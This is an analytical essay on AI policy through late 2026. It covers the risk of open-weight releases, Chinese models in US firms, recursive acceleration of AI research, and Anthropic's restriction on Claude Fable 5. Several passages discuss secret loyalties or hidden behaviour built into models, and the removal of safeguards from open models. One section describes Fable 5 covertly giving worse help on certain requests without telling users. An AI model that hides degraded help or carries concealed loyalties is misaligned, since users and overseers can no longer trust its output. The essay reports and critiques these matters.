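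Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. In software, a defender can sometimes use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and fix it the same day. Whether wide access favours defenders may therefore depend on the field, and publishing a model that is good at both hacking and biology creates both risks.

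Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A fair test of an open model would have to measure what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards. The same model could then fail the test if it were released for download but pass if it were offered only as a closed service. For the most capable models, the proposal might have much the same effect as a ban on open release, though each decision would depend on evidence about the model.

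The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Amodei acknowledged that China would have to take part for testing to be effective. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because that would serve its own interests.

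### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow. A dangerous model may add little risk if people could already do the same harm by other means. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies a year with existing tools, and the number rises to 1,100 after a release. Even if criminals used the model in 500 of those attacks, the release added only 100. If defenders then use the same model to prevent 60 attacks, the net increase is 40.

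*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst first states the threat, including who would attack and how. The second and third steps are to describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much an open model adds to the risk despite these defences, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and sets out the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

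Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models for several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some studies reached different conclusions because they covered different steps.

The framework can be applied to the finding by Epoch AI that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each:

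| Step | The case of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals attack users who have not yet installed a security fix |
| Existing risk | Skilled people can work out an attack from a fix, and some criminals reach closed models through illegal resellers |
| Existing defences | Automatic updates, network monitoring and limits on what a browser can do |
| Evidence of added risk | Attacks cost about $1,000 each, but the comparison with other methods is missing |
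| Ease of defence | Quick for a browser that updates itself, slow for equipment that nobody maintains |
| Uncertainty | How many criminals could host such a large model, and how often they would succeed |

The missing comparison matters a great deal, because a test of a model's ability does not by itself measure the harm from releasing it. Two invented prices illustrate this. If a human expert would charge $20,000 for the same attack and no other model could do it, GLM-5.3 would cut the cost by 95 per cent. If criminals could already get the attack from a closed model through a reseller for $1,200, GLM-5.3 would save them only $200.

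OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with other open and closed models before publishing them in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

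OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and its tests covered capability rather than attacks on real targets. Still, a developer can repeat this procedure before any release, and it addresses the objection that users will remove the safeguards.

The reassuring result from 2025 doesn't apply to the models of late 2026. The House committee reports that in September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared, an American frontier developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. The finding came from a competitor, but the US standards agency NIST also called the Z.ai model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. The time Anthropic had gained for defenders by withholding Mythos Preview was therefore largely over by September, at least for this ability.

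Comparing each release with existing tools also has a weakness, because every released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each of ten releases increases the harm by 5 per cent over the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the ten releases together increase the harm by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). To catch this, an analyst also needs a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do two years ago. The current baseline is more relevant to a developer deciding about a single release, because withholding its model doesn't remove the others.

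### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese open-weight models raise worries about dependence as well as criminal misuse. On 20 November 2026 two US House committees, one on homeland security and one on China, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese AI. They compared this to the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove and replace.

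IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies that the committees examined. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, while another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

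Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation that the three companies had broken the law in the parts of the House report it reviewed. The companies had practical reasons for using Chinese AI. The chairmen themselves said that no American developer yet offered an open-weight model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

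The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that runs a downloaded model on American servers doesn't have to send its data to China, and the committees acknowledge that this substantially reduces the risk. The Chinese developer also can't switch the model off. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could abandon most of its other uses almost immediately. Companies could still come to depend on new versions. The committees note that some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

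Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern. The committees warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. A developer could in principle build in a secret loyalty, as Davidson and colleagues fear leading companies might, and it would then be present in every product based on the model. Researchers can search an open model for such behaviour more thoroughly than a closed one, but they may not find it. As Composer 2 shows, a buyer may not even know which model to examine.

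The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a national effort to develop American open-weight models. The government would support this effort by giving developers access to federal computing resources and using their models itself.

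Other proposals range from disclosure rules to bans. A bipartisan bill introduced in 2025 would bar federal agencies from using AI from companies linked to foreign adversaries unless they get special approval, according to MeriTalk. In July 2026 officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had earlier examined putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. In November officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

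Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs a small number of Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). The Chinese embassy objected to politicizing trade and technology. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries.

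Amodei objects that a ban on business use would hardly affect criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. It would mainly protect American AI developers from competition. Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, asks what would make a model Chinese, since a Chinese developer may have distilled it from an American model, or an American may have retrained it.

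Bedor also recalls the failure of US export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Strong encryption spread around the world anyway, while many Americans used a weakened version designed for export. The comparison fits model weights, which anyone can copy, better than it fits the hardware needed to run them. Encryption software runs on any computer, but few organisations can host a model as large as Kimi K3, so a government could pressure the companies that do. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

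Banning Chinese models from power stations and federal contracts could reduce the risk of hidden behaviour where it would do the most damage. It would do little to prevent misuse, because an attacker in another country could still download the same weights. A general ban could also harm defenders. In July the House Homeland Security Committee said it was examining whether defenders have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. Hugging Face had faced roughly that choice two weeks earlier.

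### Who would pay for an open-weight world?

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. Ball, a former White House adviser who became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also thought that a world dominated by open weights would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

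The claim about investment depends on how long a developer can charge more than it costs to run its model. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until a free model matches it. The developer needs a six-month lead to recover its money, and would recover only half with a three-month lead. In practice, many customers don't switch immediately, and the developer can use what it learned to build its next model, so the real loss would be smaller.

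Truth on the Market replies that both of Ball's claims misunderstand how markets create value. Bedor points out that commercial software is already built on free software, because companies share the common parts and compete on the rest. Chip makers, start-ups that sell related services and large customers have reasons to pay for open models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that releasing K3 could allow far more use than Moonshot's own computing capacity could support, and help it compete. None of this shows that such companies would pay for the most expensive training runs if they had no closed frontier models to follow.

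Bostrom expected more openness to speed up AI progress, while Ball expects it to slow progress. But Bostrom was considering ideas and code, and Ball was considering trained models, which are very expensive to produce. Openness could therefore spread existing techniques faster and also reduce the money available for the next frontier model. Someone who fears a dangerous race may welcome the slower investment that Ball sees as a drawback.

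Ball works for a company that sells closed models, although Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes him as personally supportive of open ones. He also praised K3 and doubted that distillation could explain its performance, according to a copy of his post on bubbles.town. The House chairmen's plan lends some support to his prediction about the state, since the government would help pay for open models and be a major customer. But governments fund roads and basic research without taking over the economy, and several companies could still compete to host and improve models the state helped develop.

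### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, proposes public support for research without insisting that everything be open. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. He writes that universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but can hardly get access to the most advanced systems.

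He wants a research commons, an institution where scientists from universities and industry would share large amounts of computing power, access to the most capable models, and engineers to keep everything running. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Researchers could study dangerous systems without joining the company that makes them, and publish criticism without risking their jobs.

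Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies. He hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards new designs, safety techniques and tests that the companies overlook. He compares the choice to that of the early internet's engineers, who kept the basic protocols open, and many companies later built on them. The comparison is weaker for AI with dangerous abilities, because an internet protocol doesn't give each user the means to attack the others.

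A commons could provide much of the safety research benefit claimed in the open letter without giving criminals the weights. Approved researchers could examine a model's weights on secure machines, and a defender in Hugging Face's position might get help from a model without the usual filters. A commons would do less for a business that wants cheap AI under its own control, or for a country that fears being cut off, because both would still need someone else's permission.

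Konwinski doesn't say who would choose the researchers or decide whether a dangerous model should be published. If the commons only borrowed models from companies, those companies could withdraw them. If it trained its own frontier models, it would become another organization that might lose control of a system or have its weights stolen. Its managers would then face the same decision about release as a leading company, though with less commercial pressure and, ideally, more public oversight.

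## Does automated AI research make a lead grow?

A developer that is three months ahead can use its best model to speed up work on the next one. If its rivals have nothing as good, they may fall further behind with every generation. Some people expect that whichever company automates AI research first will stay ahead for good. AI was probably already speeding up research considerably at Anthropic in 2026. But rivals use AI in their research too, so a leader that speeds up does not necessarily get further ahead.

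### The feedback loop

A developer trains a model, then uses many copies of it to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Those methods produce a better model, which can do more of the research on its successor. In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build their successors with little human work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it had not reached this stage and that reaching it was not inevitable.

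Progress speeds up only if the models improve faster than the research gets harder. Suppose one generation takes 12 months, each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each generation needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before. The next generation then takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months, and the one after that takes 7.7. If each generation instead needs 1.8 times as much research, the next takes 14.4 months, so progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better at research. Research gets harder because researchers find the easy improvements first, which economists call diminishing returns.

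In the faster case, the sum implies that infinitely many generations would fit into five years. That can't happen, so something must eventually slow the loop.

Computing power is the most obvious limit. A developer with a million AI researchers still has to test their ideas on chips, and chips that run the researchers are not available for the tests. Some experiments are also slow. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the developer may find out only after weeks of training.

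People can also limit how much AI speeds up research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would be only five times as fast. This problem has already appeared at Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

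### What Anthropic measured

According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, some observers see the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. Anthropic's figures from June offer some support for both views.

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the work would also not have been done without AI. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.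 Nobody would have spent four years on them, so they did not put Anthropic four years ahead.

In March Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

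Anthropic also tests its models directly. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so it does not mean Anthropic can train real models 52 times as fast.

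Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 total hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

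Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose step was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for Anthropic's best model in November 2025. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly, and in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

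The 64 per cent therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If one moment in ten is a detour, the two results imply that Claude's suggestion would be better about 24 per cent of the time (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). For it to be better more than half the time, over two thirds of moments would have to be detours. The improvement between November and April is stronger evidence than the level, because every model was tested on the same moments.

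Anthropic argues that good judgement may not be essential, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible for the work of the past few years, but the calculation above shows how a need for judgement could still limit the speed of research. If choosing directions takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, research can become at most ten times as fast. In June, Anthropic still rated Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at AI research.

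### From more code to faster progress

A developer gets ahead by making better models sooner, and none of Anthropic's June figures measures that. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to use the increase in code to estimate how much more a researcher gets done. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree.

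To see how such an estimate works, suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding, and their total output is the geometric mean of their coding and their other work. If they produce eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, their output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But a reader of Kwa's post pointed out that the answer changes if the other work is a strict bottleneck. If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, the researcher can at most double their output, even if coding takes no time. Most of the extra code would then go into things like testing more product ideas without finding more good ones.

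Self-reports have a similar problem. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR saw reasons to doubt even these answers. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, for its small sample and the way it framed questions.

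Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which is one way to read Anthropic's figure of four. According to the summary in *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic does not expect a fourfold gain in productivity to double the speed of progress, because of diminishing returns.

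### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To measure progress itself, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

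METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

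METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found that on three of its four measures, models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as models that don't. Developers had changed several things within the same few months, including how much computing power a model uses to answer. The shift to reasoning models began in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so it can't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025. But a new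 training method could have a similar effect even if AI did little of the research behind it.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's explanation is some evidence about leads, because it implies that rivals could develop AI faster if they had the withheld information.

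Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to two.

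A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In a filing before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the redacted evidence.

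The assessment surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If AI causes 80 per cent of a doubling, it multiplies the pace by about 1.7 on its own (2 to the power of 0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. They all now expect that during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, some company will come to value its AI researchers more than the world's best human team working without AI. They acknowledge that they wrote the forecast quickly and it may contain errors. It also extends a trend that is only about a year old.

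### Google's different answer

By contrast, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved.

On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and Google intends to keep people in charge of it (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

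The two statements conflict less than they seem. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps people build its successors, which is much weaker than the strict sense. AI can also help a company finish and release four versions of a model quickly without making the underlying research much faster. Google's report still deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it is a detailed assessment, while the interview is a few remarks by an executive whose company benefits from sounding fast.

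Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research than Google does, or Google may be measuring a longer process that includes slow steps METR's index leaves out. When METR added other developers' models to its analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

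Future comparisons will probably be harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the public-model abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. Outsiders also can't test unreleased models. Anthropic's unreleased models make it much less plausible that Mythos Preview was a single jump with no lasting change of pace, though Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at the company's public models could argue that it was.

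### Can a follower use the leader's model?

Faster progress at Anthropic would widen its lead only if its followers sped up less. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote a note for METR on the economics of recursive self-improvement, has questioned whether the first company to automate research would keep its advantage. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. Once GPT-8 is on sale, a follower can use it to train its own equivalent of GPT-9. The follower benefits from the whole chain without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. If each of those cost $3 billion, it has saved $6 billion, less whatever it pays to use GPT-8.

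OpenAI has GPT-8 before anyone else and can start on GPT-9 first. The follower could still end up ahead, as Whitfill thought it might, but only with more computing power, better ideas of its own, or a leader that slows down. The follower also gets only the use of GPT-8, not the code, data and experimental records behind it, though a model that is very good at research might help to recreate them.

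The leader can respond by withholding its best model. It can keep the model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one, or sell narrow products of little use for AI research. It can also limit how much outsiders use the model, which matters if research requires running very many copies. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of some models so that competitors can't train on it, and Anthropic limits how much Fable 5 helps with frontier AI research.

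Leaders sometimes hold back models that are useful for research. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased model, Model 2, that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic may have held Model 2 back because it was too specialised or too dangerous, or because releasing it would have sped up other developers.

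Withholding a model costs the leader money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd describes a commercial loop alongside the technical one, in which revenue pays for the computing power that produces better models. The combined revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and early in 2026 it was growing at eight times a year. A leader that sells only its second-best model gives up some of that revenue, and a rival that sells its best model may attract the leader's customers.

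Secrecy can also fail, if someone steals the weights or if employees who know the methods leave for a rival.

### An example with two developers

Suppose raising a model by one level takes 60 units of research. A developer does 10 units a month with a level 1 model, 12 with level 2, 15 with level 3, 20 with level 4, 30 with level 5 and 60 with level 6. Two developers have equally good staff and the same number of chips, but the follower reaches level 1 three months after the leader. The table gives the month in which each developer reaches each level. In the last column, the leader releases each model immediately and the follower uses it for research.

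| Level | Leader | Follower without access | Follower with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 18 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| 6 | 20 | 23 | 20.5 |

Without access, the follower goes through the same loop as the leader three months later, so the capability lead stays at three months. But each month brings more progress than the last, so the gap between the two developers' models grows. The leader is half a level ahead in month 3 and one and a third levels ahead by month 20.

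If the follower has access to the leader's models, both developers work at the same speed and the follower stays half a level behind. As progress speeds up, half a level takes less time, so the lead shrinks from three months to two weeks. The leader could prevent this by delaying each release by three months, because by then the follower would have an equally good model of its own.

The result changes if the follower has fewer chips and so works at half the leader's speed with any given model. Without access, it reaches level 3 in month 25, 14 months after the leader. With access, it gets there in month 19, but the lead still grows from three months to eight.

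The example assumes that research gets no harder from one level to the next and that a rented model is as useful as one's own. Both assumptions are generous, and the second favors the follower. But the example shows that a gap in capability and a gap in time, which people often treat as one, grow under different conditions. An accelerating loop is enough to widen the capability gap between a leader and a follower that can't use the leader's models. The follower falls further behind in time only if it also has a disadvantage in research itself, such as fewer chips or worse methods.

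The public record up to December 2026 looks more like a constant lead in time than a growing one. Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the closed frontier in the summer, and again in December. But if frontier progress is now twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much improvement as a six-month lead used to. Unreleased models could also hide a growing lead.

### Would the first company win for good?

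The first company to automate AI research would probably not gain a long lead over rivals with similar computing power unless it kept its best models and methods secret. A lead over Chinese developers is more likely to grow, because they have far fewer advanced chips. Anthropic expects that with full recursive self-improvement, the pace of AI progress would depend entirely on computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods.

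Even a growing lead may not be permanent. If the loop runs into diminishing returns, the leader slows down first, and the followers keep gaining until their returns diminish too. A lead becomes permanent only if the loop keeps accelerating for a long time or the leader uses a temporary advantage to stop the others, for example by breaking into their systems or persuading its government to shut them down. In the example without access, the leader's best model is two levels above the follower's in month 20, and the follower needs another three months to catch up. Whether three months is long enough to act depends on what a model two levels better can do outside the laboratory, which cannot be determined by measuring research speed.

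## Should a leading developer refuse to help others build frontier AI?

A leading developer can stop rivals from using its best model to speed up their AI research by keeping the model from their researchers. It can still sell the model while limiting how much it helps with AI research. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at first without telling the affected users. People in the field had predicted for years that companies would deny others this kind of help, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*.

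Much of the argument that followed confused whether Anthropic should restrict such help with whether it should do so secretly. Even if a company is right to refuse a request, it may be wrong to hide the refusal.

### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points to page 13, where Anthropic disclosed that the model would be less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were the software for the first and largest stage of training, the systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of AI chips.

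Fable 5 also had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of these flagged a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. For requests about frontier AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of its help without notifying the user. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, in which Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

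*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, then at a think tank, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Some critics usually agree with Anthropic about safety.

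On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible, as Fortune (2026) reports. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programs that use the API would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card the next day.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which still applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Flagged requests now go to Opus 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8. Anthropic has also extended the restriction to Opus 5.5, but not to Opus 5, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The restriction has remained long after the US government lifted its own limits on Fable 5 on 30 June, a date reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic doesn't advertise the restriction much. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and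 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions only the cybersecurity and biology safeguards in its introduction.

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google limits its models in a similar way.

### How much help do rivals lose?

When Anthropic flags a developer's request today, Opus 5 answers it instead of Fable 5.2, so the developer loses only the difference between the two. That difference can be considerable. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune that it performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8, then the fallback. But Anthropic has since made Opus 5 the fallback. If it keeps upgrading the fallback, other developers will get better help with each generation, but later than Anthropic's own researchers do.

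A rival can also use another company's model. Suppose Fable would make a rival's research 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's refusal slows that research by about 7 per cent if the best alternative would make it 1.4 times as fast, and by about 27 per cent if the best alternative would make it only 1.1 times as fast. The restriction matters most when Anthropic is far ahead of everyone else, or when the other leading companies restrict their models too. If OpenAI and Google don't restrict theirs, Anthropic is probably giving up some customers for a small delay.

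### Safety, security and profit

In the revised system card, Anthropic (2026) says its main reason is concern about speeding up other developers who would build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It also worries about accelerating AI development as a whole, though it is uncertain how severe these risks are.

Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the developers most willing to ignore safety may also be willing to ignore a contract. A filter still affects those developers, even if they hide who they are, because it can examine each request regardless of who sends it. Blocking accounts one by one does little against a company that uses thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing.

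However, a filter that examines only the request would restrict a rival whose safeguards were better than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's reason applies to rivals without matching safeguards. In cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic lets organisations apply for fewer restrictions if they can show a legitimate purpose, but its help pages describe no such route for frontier AI development. If safety were the restriction's only purpose, one would expect Anthropic to offer such a route to developers who can prove that they take good precautions. Running it would be awkward, because Anthropic would have to judge its competitors, and they would have to show it their secrets.

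Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in refusing. In *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for programmers, it defines the category as requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict, and doesn't mention safety. Investors would hardly want Anthropic to help competitors catch up, and Goldman points out that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before it released Fable 5.

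National security may be a third motive. Transformer reports that Anthropic doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode America's advantage, and Understanding AI read the original passage as a sign of worry about Chinese rivals. The current list of restricted tasks includes writing kernels (the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips", which Anthropic doesn't name. Such software would be especially valuable to companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips, including most Chinese developers.

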